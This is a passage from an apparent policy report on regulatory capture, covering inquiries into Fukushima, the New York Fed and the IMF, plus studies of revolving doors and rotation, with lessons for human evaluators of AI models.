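On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down. Many groups investigated the accident, each from its own perspective (International House of Japan, 2026). The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations considered adding a team to study legal regulation, but decided that its three existing teams were already raising the issues. Japan's parliament went further into regulation by creating an independent commission, the first in its constitutional history, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission had the power to demand documents. It interviewed more than 1,100 people in about six months and broadcast its hearings.

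*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan in July 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. The regulators also knew less than the companies did, so they let the companies shape the rules.

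In the early 1990s, a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It told the operators they need not, because such a loss was so unlikely, and then asked them to explain in writing why the precaution was unnecessary. Fukushima Daiichi lost its power for days in 2011. The investigators also found that the safety agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's ground level could cause a total blackout. The agency knew TEPCO had done nothing about it, but issued no order.

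Kurokawa's preface to the English edition blames Japanese culture, including obedience, reluctance to question authority and insularity. The National Diet of Japan warns that this edition is only a selection from the official Japanese text, which did not make the cultural argument in that form. The argument is also weak, because the Onagawa plant's managers shared a national culture and a regulator with TEPCO's, yet Onagawa survived the tsunami. It belongs to a different company and was closer to the earthquake, but its builders had put it on higher ground. Kurokawa later published a book whose Japanese title combines the terms "regulatory capture" and "groupthink", but the commission's detailed findings mostly concern regulatory capture. The regulators had heard of the danger and had let the companies talk them out of acting.

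### Bank examiners who softened their findings

The New York Fed supervises several of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, hired David Beim, a former professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong before the financial crisis, according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture*. Beim could not compel anyone, but he could ask whatever he liked. In exchange, the results were to remain secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

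Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the greatest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's culture. Examiners feared making mistakes and contradicting their superiors. Managers diluted findings by putting each one through several layers of review and seeking consensus. Some could use secrecy to shield the banks they supervised. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) quotes the report as saying that, according to a number of people, "supervisors paid excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told Beim that he had seen capture set in within his first three weeks on the job.

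Common Dreams calls this a culture of groupthink, but the term fits only loosely. Janis described people who keep quiet because they value the group, while many of the examiners in Beim's report did so because they feared their bosses. They knew what they had found, and a manager with different priorities could have learned it from them immediately.

Beim urged the New York Fed to hire and encourage expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, which calls for ending the Federal Reserve's regulatory role, objects that he treated capture as a managerial problem and so missed its causes. The objection has some merit, since a bold examiner still reports to managers who may have their own reasons for deferring to a bank. But the New York Fed did hire such examiners, so Beim's diagnosis could be checked.

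One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in late 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change that view, and in May 2012 the New York Fed dismissed her. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which journalists made public in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings, and the courts rejected her claim on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. The recordings led to a Senate hearing, where the law professor Hockett (2014) discussed possible shortcomings in how the Fed had carried out recommendations such as Beim's.

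### Economists who trusted other economists

The IMF monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries of dangers. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of IMF management, examined the years 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators used internal documents, a staff survey, and interviews with governments, board members, IMF staff, private financial firms and other international bodies. They assessed whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that led to the crisis and had told anyone, not whether it had predicted the crisis itself.

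For the most part, the IMF had not. It praised the light regulation of American finance and recommended American and British methods to other rich countries. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, it argued that the growing share of unconventional mortgages was no great worry. It reasoned that a slower housing market would probably do little damage to the financial system, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had sold many of the loans to investors. A year later it still forecast strong growth and had concluded that the risks to the world economy had declined.

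The evaluators named groupthink among the main causes and cited Janis. They described IMF staff as "a cohesive group of macroeconomists" who believed that market discipline would keep banks safe and that crises seldom happened in advanced economies. The models the staff most admired represented money and asset markets only crudely. More data would not have helped much, since the IMF had obtained no additional data when it estimated in April 2008 that financial losses could reach $1 trillion.

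The evaluators also suspected what they called intellectual capture, by governments and central banks rather than companies. Staff felt uncomfortable contradicting authorities that had better data and many distinguished economists. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* points out that the IMF's views on the United States paralleled the Federal Reserve's even when the strains in housing and finance were evident. Staff reported no overt American pressure to change their messages, but some other large countries did press them to tone down criticism, and one staff member described the closing meetings as negotiations over language. The evaluators generally thought that staff censored themselves more than governments censored them. Several senior people said that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody suffered for agreeing with a faulty assessment.

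In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put his speech on its website but did not change its work programme or its main publications. When the evaluators asked why, most people said that staff had thought the danger improbable because they considered financial markets inherently stable. Others said that colleagues resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial questions. IMF specialists also sketched a possible systemic crisis in a background paper for international talks in 2006–07, but nobody followed that up either.

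Others at the IMF shared Rajan's doubts. In spring 2005 one board member said that the favourable outlook "merely describes the calm before the storm". In 2006 most of the staff who reviewed the IMF's report on financial stability doubted its claim that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. This counts against a diagnosis of groupthink, because these doubters did speak up, but the organisation lost track of what they said. Departments sent comments on each other's drafts too late to change much. Almost half of the surveyed economists who worked on individual countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's report on financial stability.

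Frequent rotation can leave officials knowing too little to argue with the people they oversee. The evaluation also found that staff moved so often that country teams were always catching up, which made it hard for them to develop alternative views. Staff working on countries with complex financial systems were reluctant to raise difficult subjects on a first visit.

### Which causes recur

| Cause | 737 MAX | Fukushima | New York Fed | IMF |
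|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on industry knowledge | Boeing employees did much of the checking | Regulators knew less than operators | Too few expert examiners | Staff relied on national authorities' data and judgement |
| Career paths | Representatives worked for Boeing | Officials moved to and from the promoting ministry | Not prominent | Frequent moves between countries |
| Deference | FAA managers sided with Boeing against their engineers | Regulators asked operators what they wanted | Supervisors deferred to banks | Staff were in awe of leading central banks |
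| Punished dissent | Representatives reported undue pressure | Not prominent | Examiners feared contradicting bosses | Staff feared for their careers |
| Mandate to promote the industry | Congress removed it in 1996 | Yes, through the ministry | No | No |
| Uniform training | Not prominent | Not prominent | Not prominent | Yes |

Deference and some lack of independent knowledge appear in every column. The two probably reinforce each other, since an overseer who cannot check a claim has little choice but to accept it. A duty to promote the industry was central only in Japan. The FAA had lost that duty two decades before it approved the 737 MAX, so removing the duty does not always prevent deference.

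Uniform training features prominently only in the findings on the IMF. It may have mattered less elsewhere, or investigators may rarely look for it. Its effects are harder to document than a manager overruling an engineer, because emails and minutes don't record questions that nobody thought to ask. Investigators who trained in the same field may not think of those questions either.

### Outsiders who challenged the overseers

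Several of these bodies already had critics with a formal role. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's regulator at its government's invitation. A team that visited Japan in June 2007 advised the government to clarify how the safety agency's work differed from the Nuclear Safety Commission's, and suggested that the law could express the agency's independence more clearly. Japan had no legal duty to comply. When the tsunami came, the agency still belonged to the same ministry and the two bodies still divided the work.

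The visitors had also judged the agency to be independent in practice, but Kurokawa's commission found the opposite five years later. A visiting team has about a week and sees mostly what its hosts show it. Its members do the same job at home, so they may share their hosts' assumptions about what a good regulator looks like.

The IMF's evaluation office had more time and better access, but its record is mixed too. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2006) found that the IMF's economic and financial analysts worked in separate "silos" and that their two main publications were poorly integrated. The IMF's board discussed such reports and its management replied to them, but the weakness remained when the crisis began. In 2011 the office noted that reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems for over a decade.

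The office may also have softened its own findings. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independence of IMF's evaluation arm questioned* (2006), the first draft of the office's report on the Argentine crisis of 2001 stressed mistakes by IMF staff and management, while the final version stressed the failures of Argentine policy makers. Outside experts who later reviewed the office concluded that it had accommodated "management and staff sensitivities" and that this made the report less valuable. Evaluators inside an institution can face the same social pressure as everyone else there.

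In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of reactor experts, told the US Atomic Energy Commission that it could not yet be confident in the safety of a proposed reactor near Detroit. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, approved construction anyway and did not publish the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring its reports on licence applications to be public. The Detroit reactor partly melted in 1966, without a large release of radiation.

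The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff normally reply to its recommendations in writing. The NRC can overrule the committee, but Congress and the industry's critics can see when it does. The committee's questions have led to design changes. In 2020 it raised concerns that water without enough boron, which absorbs neutrons, could collect in NuScale's proposed small reactor and reach the core after an accident. NuScale altered the design before the NRC approved it. The committee's position is now less secure, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the minimum that the law requires.

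NRC employees who disagree with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews the objection, including a member chosen from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee may appeal. The NRC must therefore answer the objection, but it can reject it. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The NRC rejected his view in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck did receive a reasoned reply that outsiders could later read, which the examiners Beim described could not expect.

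Four of the nine voting members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, are external members appointed by the finance minister. In August 2005 the Governor, Mervyn King, and three other Bank officials voted to leave rates unchanged. All four external members and the Bank's chief economist voted for a cut, and rates fell. If the external members had only been advisers, the officials would have defeated the cut by four votes to one. But a lone dissenter with a vote may still fail to persuade colleagues. David Blanchflower, an external member, voted repeatedly for lower rates in 2008 because he expected a recession. His colleagues outvoted him until the autumn, when the recession had already begun.

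The Bank also has an Independent Evaluation Office, created in 2014, which reports to the Bank's board of directors. Its staff supported a review of the Bank's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke made 12 recommendations in 2024 and the Bank accepted them all. It has since given more prominence to alternative scenarios, as he advised. It is harder to tell whether that has changed any interest-rate decision.

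The outsiders who clearly changed a result had a vote, or asked expert questions that an applicant had to answer satisfactorily before getting a licence. The IAEA team and the IMF's evaluators gave general advice between decisions, and the institutions they advised could welcome it without acting on it.

### What happened to the reforms

Japan abolished both of its nuclear safety bodies in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority can also require old reactors to meet new safety rules, which was mostly voluntary under its predecessors. An IAEA team that visited in January 2016 praised the authority's independence and transparency but thought its inspections were too rigid and its staff needed more expertise.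 In response, Parliament changed the inspection law in 2017, and a new system began in 2020.

In November 2024 the authority also refused a powerful applicant, rejecting the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. It was the first such refusal under the new rules. There are also signs of older habits. In 2022 a campaign group revealed that the authority's staff had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with officials from the ministry that promotes nuclear power before the commissioners took up the question. The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwata, said that it did not make reactors safer. A public split vote is at least better evidence of independent judgement than the unanimity of the old regulators.

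In the United States, Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each of a manufacturer's representatives, who may speak to it directly, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The same law created an expert panel to examine the results. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives, but that managers could still use pay and lay-off rankings against them.

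A month before that report, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision and also criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory. The delegation reform had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, but this failure was in production. After the blowout, the FAA capped Boeing's monthly production of the aircraft, which it had not done after the two crashes.

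The Federal Reserve moved some control over the largest banks from individual regional Reserve Banks, including New York, to a committee drawn from across the system. After the Segarra recordings, the Fed's inspector general looked at whether examiners felt free to disagree. His 2016 report found that their willingness to share views varied between Reserve Banks and even between teams in the same one. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was supervised by the San Francisco Fed, failed. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had been too slow to force it to fix them. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. Apparently, a regulator can repair the culture of one office and still have the same problem in another a decade later, after the political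 mood has changed.

The staff reply from the IMF (2011) lists a regular exercise to look for unlikely but severe dangers, more research on the links between finance and the wider economy, reports on how trouble in large economies could spread, and mandatory stability assessments for major financial centres. The staff admitted that it would be harder to get this work into frank discussions with governments, "at least in private". In 2019 the IMF's evaluation office found that financial surveillance had improved substantially but that its quality and influence were still uneven. These reforms mostly add analysis and do less about the senior economists' belief that open disagreement could end a career.

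### Regulators with the same faults and no disaster

All four inquiries followed a failure, and warnings that look decisive in hindsight may have been made among dozens of false alarms. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, which it considered useful for drawing lessons, and it called its ranking of the causes subjective. It also discarded unusual views from its interviews unless it found other support for them. This is normal practice in evaluation, but it seems poorly suited to studying an institution that had ignored its dissenters.

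Studying only failures can also make a harmless trait look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 regulators depend on industry for expertise, and five of the 100 have a disaster purely by chance. On average, four of the five inquiries will find a regulator that depended on industry, and each may blame the disaster on that dependence. To learn whether dependence matters, one would need to know how common it is among the other 95.

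Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had much the same training as those at the IMF and worked even more closely with central bankers. Yet its chief economist, William White, warned for years before 2008 that cheap credit would lead to trouble. Uniform training and close contact with the authorities did not keep his team from seeing the danger, though his warnings did little to change central banks' actions. White later served on the group that advised the IMF's evaluators.

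French nuclear regulation resembles Japan's more closely. For decades the safety authority was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power, or answered jointly to it and another ministry. It became independent only in 2006. Its leaders often came from the same elite corps of state engineers as senior people in the nuclear industry, and regulators preferred technical discussion with the operator to formal confrontation. France had the same apparent weaknesses as Japan, including dependence on industry knowledge, but it has had no accident on the scale of Fukushima, although fuel partly melted in two reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980. The authority could also be tough with the national electricity company, which it forced in 2016 to shut down several reactors early to check their steel for excess carbon.

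France may have avoided a catastrophic release because close contact between equally expert engineers made the regulator better informed, which outweighed any loss of independence. It may also have been lucky. Its reactors have run for more than 2,000 reactor-years. Even if its regulation were poor enough to allow one catastrophic release every 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of none in 2,000 would be 67 per cent (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). Japan ran commercial reactors for more than 40 years without a large release before March 2011.

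## Statistical studies of regulators' careers, rotation and pay

Unlike the inquiries, statistical studies can include decisions that ended well. Economists have studied regulators who later joined industry, supervisors who identify with the industry they oversee, examiners who return to the same company year after year, and evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. AI oversight bodies are too few and too new for such studies, so the evidence comes from patents, securities law, insurance, banking, auditing and bond ratings.

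### Leniency or strictness as a way to get hired

A company might hire a former regulator to repay past favours, the kind of deal that Laffont and Tirole modelled. Economists call this the quid pro quo account. A company might also hire a regulator because she knows the rules and is good at her job, which economists call the human-capital or schooling account. On this account, the hope of an industry job makes officials stricter, because enforcement lets them demonstrate their skill. For example, a government lawyer who wins a hard case shows law firms what she can do.

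If the capture account is right, officials who left for industry should have been more lenient in office than colleagues who stayed, because they traded leniency for jobs, whereas the human-capital account implies they should have been stricter, to display their skill. Zheng notes in *The revolving door* that scholars developed the human-capital account because a growing number of studies had found no clear capture effect or the reverse.

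Strictness of this kind is not always good for the public. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi point out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that officials who will later sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated rules.

### Patent examiners who favoured future employers

The most convincing evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office suits such a study because it assigns applications within each technical group roughly at random, so examiners cannot pick easy cases from a favourite firm. Examiners also have a lot of freedom, because supervisors must review their decisions but usually approve them with little scrutiny.

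Overall, 63 per cent of patent applications succeeded. Examiners who later left for law firms had a grant rate about 4.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues' for applicants in general, and a further 8.5 to 11.9 points higher for the firm that later hired them. If a firm's application happened to be assigned to an examiner it later hired, its chance of a patent rose by about a quarter, to nearly 80 per cent.

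Tabakovic and Wollmann tested in several ways whether examiners had granted a firm more patents, and later applied to work there, simply because they admired its work. Examiners also granted about 5 points more patents to other law firms in the eventual employer's postal district, where they might also have hoped for a job. The favouritism grew when jobs were plentiful, averaging 16 points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in weak years. It's hard to see why honest admiration for a firm would follow the job market.

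One test used the location of examiners' universities, because people often want to work near where they studied. Examiners who left the patent office tended to join firms near their old university, and while still in office they had granted more patents to firms near it. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern in their grants, which suggests that loyalty to a home region was not the reason.

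The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents. Citations measure quality only roughly, but we would expect this gap if examiners had lowered their standards.

None of this shows that anyone made a deal. As Tabakovic and Wollmann say, a tacit understanding, or just a habit of not annoying potential employers, would produce the same data. The study therefore comes close to establishing a shift in the industry's favour, but it does not show the industry intent that Carpenter and Moss require. The officials it studied were also junior and made many small decisions alone. On a team that spends weeks testing one AI model, more colleagues see each person's work, but each decision matters far more to the company.

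*The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) tracked the careers of the commissioners who head insurance regulation in each American state. After their terms, 38 per cent worked in the industry, and these commissioners had been more lenient about whether insurers held enough capital. During the 2008 crisis, insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10 per cent. Comparing commissioners gives weaker evidence than comparing patent examiners' own decisions, because a commissioner who had always sympathised with insurers might be both lenient and easy for an insurer to hire.

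### Regulators who were strict and still got jobs

Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive.

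SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages in cases that included damages, but did not differ on the other measures. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been clearly tougher. Compared with lawyers who joined firms with a typical amount of SEC work, those who joined firms in the top quarter had won 28 per cent higher damages, and their cases had been 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favours, as enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers who left for law firms had worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

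The main weakness is that deHaan and colleagues could see only the cases that the SEC brought. Suppose two lawyers each investigate four serious frauds worth $10 million each in damages and six minor ones worth $1 million each. One brings all ten cases and wins an average of $4.6 million. The other hopes for a job, drops the six minor cases and wins an average of $10 million. In the data, the lawyer who dropped most of her cases looks more than twice as tough. The researchers tried to check for this using cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found difficult to drop. Outcomes in those cases were no different, which offers some reassurance, though only indirectly.

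Lucca and colleagues studied the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a federal or state banking regulator. They also counted severe enforcement actions, such as orders that restrict a bank's growth, in each state and year. During periods of tough enforcement, slightly more supervisors left for the private sector, and many more people joined the regulators. If supervisors went easy on banks to get jobs, banks should have hired fewer of them in those periods.

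The result fits poorly with the quid pro quo account, but it concerns whole agencies. Enforcement increases when banks are in trouble, and those banks may need people who understand regulators, however strict or lenient those people were. A supervisor could also have spared one bank while the agency as a whole was being tough. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and do not claim to have ruled out favours on a smaller scale.

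*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) followed American financial firms that appointed former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to the industry, on the day of the announcement, which may reflect investors' hopes of special treatment from the regulator. In the next quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average level, and firms borrowed less. Hiring someone from an agency that did not regulate the firm had no such effect. Shive and Forster conclude that firms hire former regulators mainly when they need to reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator has told them to.

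Such a firm might have become safer whomever it hired. The result is also little evidence of how the official behaved before leaving. Shive and Forster found few signs of lighter fines or less enforcement in the two years before or after a hire, but they could observe only actions that regulators made public. Most bank supervision is confidential, including softened findings like those David Beim heard about at the New York Fed.

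### Why the studies disagree

The studies of the SEC and the banks test whether officials who leave are lenient overall, while the patent study also tests whether they are lenient towards a particular future employer. An official can be lenient towards one firm while being strict with nearly everyone else.

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) summarises Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, which fits the human-capital account, in which employers hire for skill. But analysts who had been generous to a particular bank were more likely to get a job there. The pattern is similar among patent examiners. Those who left for law firms had granted patents that received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents did, except when they were judging firms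 they might work for.

The prospective employer also matters. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC get more work when companies fear the SEC, so an SEC lawyer who is hard on a company doesn't hurt the law firm that may later hire her. Patent law firms want the applications they file to succeed, which gives an examiner who hopes to join one a reason to be lenient. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the developer whose model she is testing is probably in the examiner's position, while one who hopes to join a consultancy that prepares developers for tests might benefit from a reputation for severity. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the revolving door is more desirable at some agencies than at others.

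Hiring former officials can also cost the public money even if they did no favours while in office. Emery and Faccio examined about 420,000 people in senior corporate positions and 187 federal agencies. In years after a company hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a government contract was at least 74 per cent higher than well before the hire. Such companies were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, they got 24 per cent larger price increases. The pattern was strongest in simple contracts, where there should be less to renegotiate. Emery and Faccio mostly attribute the extra contracts to the official's knowledge and connections. They also found that contracts had become more common in the year before the hire, but could not tie that increase to the officials with the most power to grant favours.

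Some officials do explicitly trade favors for jobs. Emery and Faccio mention Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who went to prison after inflating the price of a deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, which later employed her. But studies of averages are little help in estimating how common such cases are, since a few corrupt officials would barely change an average across hundreds of honest ones.

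### What happens when the law limits the next job

If officials are lenient because they want industry jobs, a law that makes those jobs less valuable should make the officials stricter. Testing this is better than comparing officials who left with those who stayed, because the two groups may differ in talent or outlook. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) tests it with a federal rule that bars senior officials from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave. The rule covers only people above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. The study used payroll records for 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021.

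In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just below the salary threshold above which the rule restricts moves to industry. The researchers estimate that about half of the staff were responding to the rule, and gave up an average of $6,400 to stay below the threshold. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its employees began to cluster below the threshold only after that. People do not usually turn down pay rises, so this is good evidence that these employees value a clear path to industry.

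The end of the exemption also reduced the outside prospects of SEC lawyers who were already above the threshold. Their enforcement activity then increased compared with that of lawyers below it. This supports the quid pro quo account, in the same agency where deHaan and colleagues had found tougher lawyers leaving for specialist firms. But the evidence comes from one change at one agency. The SEC also got a new chair in 2013, and senior lawyers may have responded more strongly to her priorities than junior ones did.

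Joseph Kalmenovitz also found, with Duchin and Wang, that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who do not. This seems to contradict the other result, but both can be true. Energetic people may be stricter in government and also get more offers from industry, so comparing different people would make the revolving door look beneficial. A particular lawyer may still be a little softer when she has an attractive job to lose. To decide on a cooling-off rule, a government needs to know how the same person would behave with and without it, so the evidence from the SEC's rule change is more useful.

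The effects of such rules may be small, though. Using a model built from their estimates, Kalmenovitz and colleagues predicted that if the ban lasted two years, leniency would fall by 0.5 per cent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The changes are small partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their pay down. Wirsching found that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law stopped higher-paid staff from lobbying their former bosses for a year. Those who kept their pay just under the limit were more likely to become lobbyists.

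A rule without a salary threshold would be harder to dodge. According to Emery and Faccio, Tenekedjieva found that state laws restricting insurance commissioners' later jobs led to stricter oversight. But such a rule would put off more of the people regulators want to hire, and regulators already struggle to keep experts. In the CVs that Lucca and colleagues collected, about 88 per cent of people who became banking regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Staff with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others.

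### Supervisors who identify with the industry

Officials may also sincerely share the industry's outlook. For *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan surveyed financial supervisors in the Netherlands about how strongly they identified with the financial sector. Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector tended to identify with it more, and those who identified with it more tended to perform worse as supervisors.

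This is rare direct evidence for the mechanism that Kwak proposed, but it comes from one questionnaire in one small country. Veltrop and de Haan's study was also observational, so causation could run the other way. Supervisors who were doing badly may have grown disillusioned with their agency and felt closer to their old colleagues. The survey measured identification and performance, not whether supervisors treated any bank more leniently.

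Studies of officials' earlier jobs have produced mixed results. In a smaller part of their data, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Later economists disagree about how to summarise a 1979 study of US broadcasting regulators by William Gormley. Emery and Faccio cite it as linking recruits from broadcasting with decisions that favoured broadcasters, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite it among evidence against a pro-industry bias.

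Studying regulators' former employers may be the wrong way to look for capture. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on ordinary SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and are more concerned about the outlook of the officials who lead the SEC's divisions. A few such officials can set priorities for hundreds of staff, but there are too few of them to study with most statistical methods.

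Researchers can also look for a shared outlook by checking who never goes through the revolving door. An essay in ProMarket examined career moves between the SEC's enforcement division and the law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the division's attorneys whom the author identified in 2015 left to do that work, and none of its managers in January 2020 had done it before, although SEC leaders describe these private lawsuits as an essential supplement to their own work. The essay suggests that cultural capture may be responsible, but shareholders' law firms might also hire few people or look for different skills. A count of careers also cannot show whether any case would have ended differently. The same count would be easy to do for an AI institute, by comparing how many of its staff came from developers and their close associates with how many came from, for example,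 consumer groups or hospitals that use AI.

Recent work suggests that regulators recruited from industry lose their old loyalties slowly. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) studied SEC staff who review companies' filings and have indirect connections to those companies through earlier jobs. They explain in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that recruits from industry take on the regulator's norms over several years. Cooling-off periods usually last a year or two and cover only direct ties, so they may end too early and miss people who never worked for the company itself. If recruits do adapt this slowly, many of those at an agency with high turnover leave before they have stopped thinking like industry.

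### Rotating the person, the firm or the agency

Rotation is supposed to interrupt a regulator's relationship with a firm before it becomes too comfortable. But the term covers several quite different policies, and evidence for one may not support another.

| What changes | What this interrupts | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The individual inspector or partner | Personal familiarity | The employer, its methods and its fee from the client |
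| The firm | Dependence on one client's repeat business | The profession's training, and often the client's right to choose |
| The agency | An agency's loyalty to its region or its political masters | The law, and perhaps the test itself |

The clearest evidence for rotating individuals comes from factories that make medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah compared the results of US Food and Drug Administration inspections with later product recalls. Bad results predicted recalls when the inspector was new to the plant, but did so less reliably when the same inspector returned. Returning inspectors may have become friendly with the staff or stopped noticing familiar faults. Rotation would help in either case. But the agency did not assign inspectors at random, and recalls depend partly on a company's willingness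 to admit a fault.

Many countries require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over to a colleague after a set period, five years in the United States. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied this in China, using normally secret records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year and also in the departing partner's last year. Departing partners seem to have checked more carefully when they knew that someone else was about to see their work. If so, some of the benefit of rotation comes from the prospect of review, and an oversight body could get that benefit by having a second team recheck a sample of evaluations.

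American evidence is less encouraging. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used data from the US audit regulator and found no sign that audit quality declined as partners approached the five-year limit, and little sign that a new partner improved it. New partners did spend more hours on the audit, for lower fees, which is roughly what one would expect if they had to relearn the client. Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) found that companies announced more corrections to past accounts after a new partner arrived, although new errors were no less common. The researchers could not assign partners at random either, and audit firms plan these handovers carefully, so the results show the effects of rotation when a firm has years to prepare and plenty of trained staff, advantages that few AI evaluators have.

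Replacing the whole firm has greater drawbacks. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked longer hours than usual in the first year, but that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. A plausible explanation is that a new auditor takes years to understand a large company, but measures of earnings quality are indirect, and companies' circumstances can change at the same time as their auditors. The European Union nevertheless made firm rotation compulsory for many companies in 2016, generally after ten years. The American audit regulator considered a similar rule in 2011 and later dropped it.

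A frontier developer changes much faster than a typical manufacturer. If an evaluator needed even one year to learn a developer's systems, a rule that replaced evaluators every two years would mean that the current one was still learning half the time. The IMF's country teams had much the same problem. Longer terms with overlapping handovers would preserve more knowledge, but evaluators would also grow more familiar with the developers they oversee.

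The best study of rotation between agencies is *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them at fixed intervals. The schedule is predetermined, according to Hoover Institution notes of a talk by Seru, so a bank could not arrange to face the gentler examiner when it was in trouble. A bank's condition should not depend on whose turn it was, so any consistent difference in ratings must come from the agencies.

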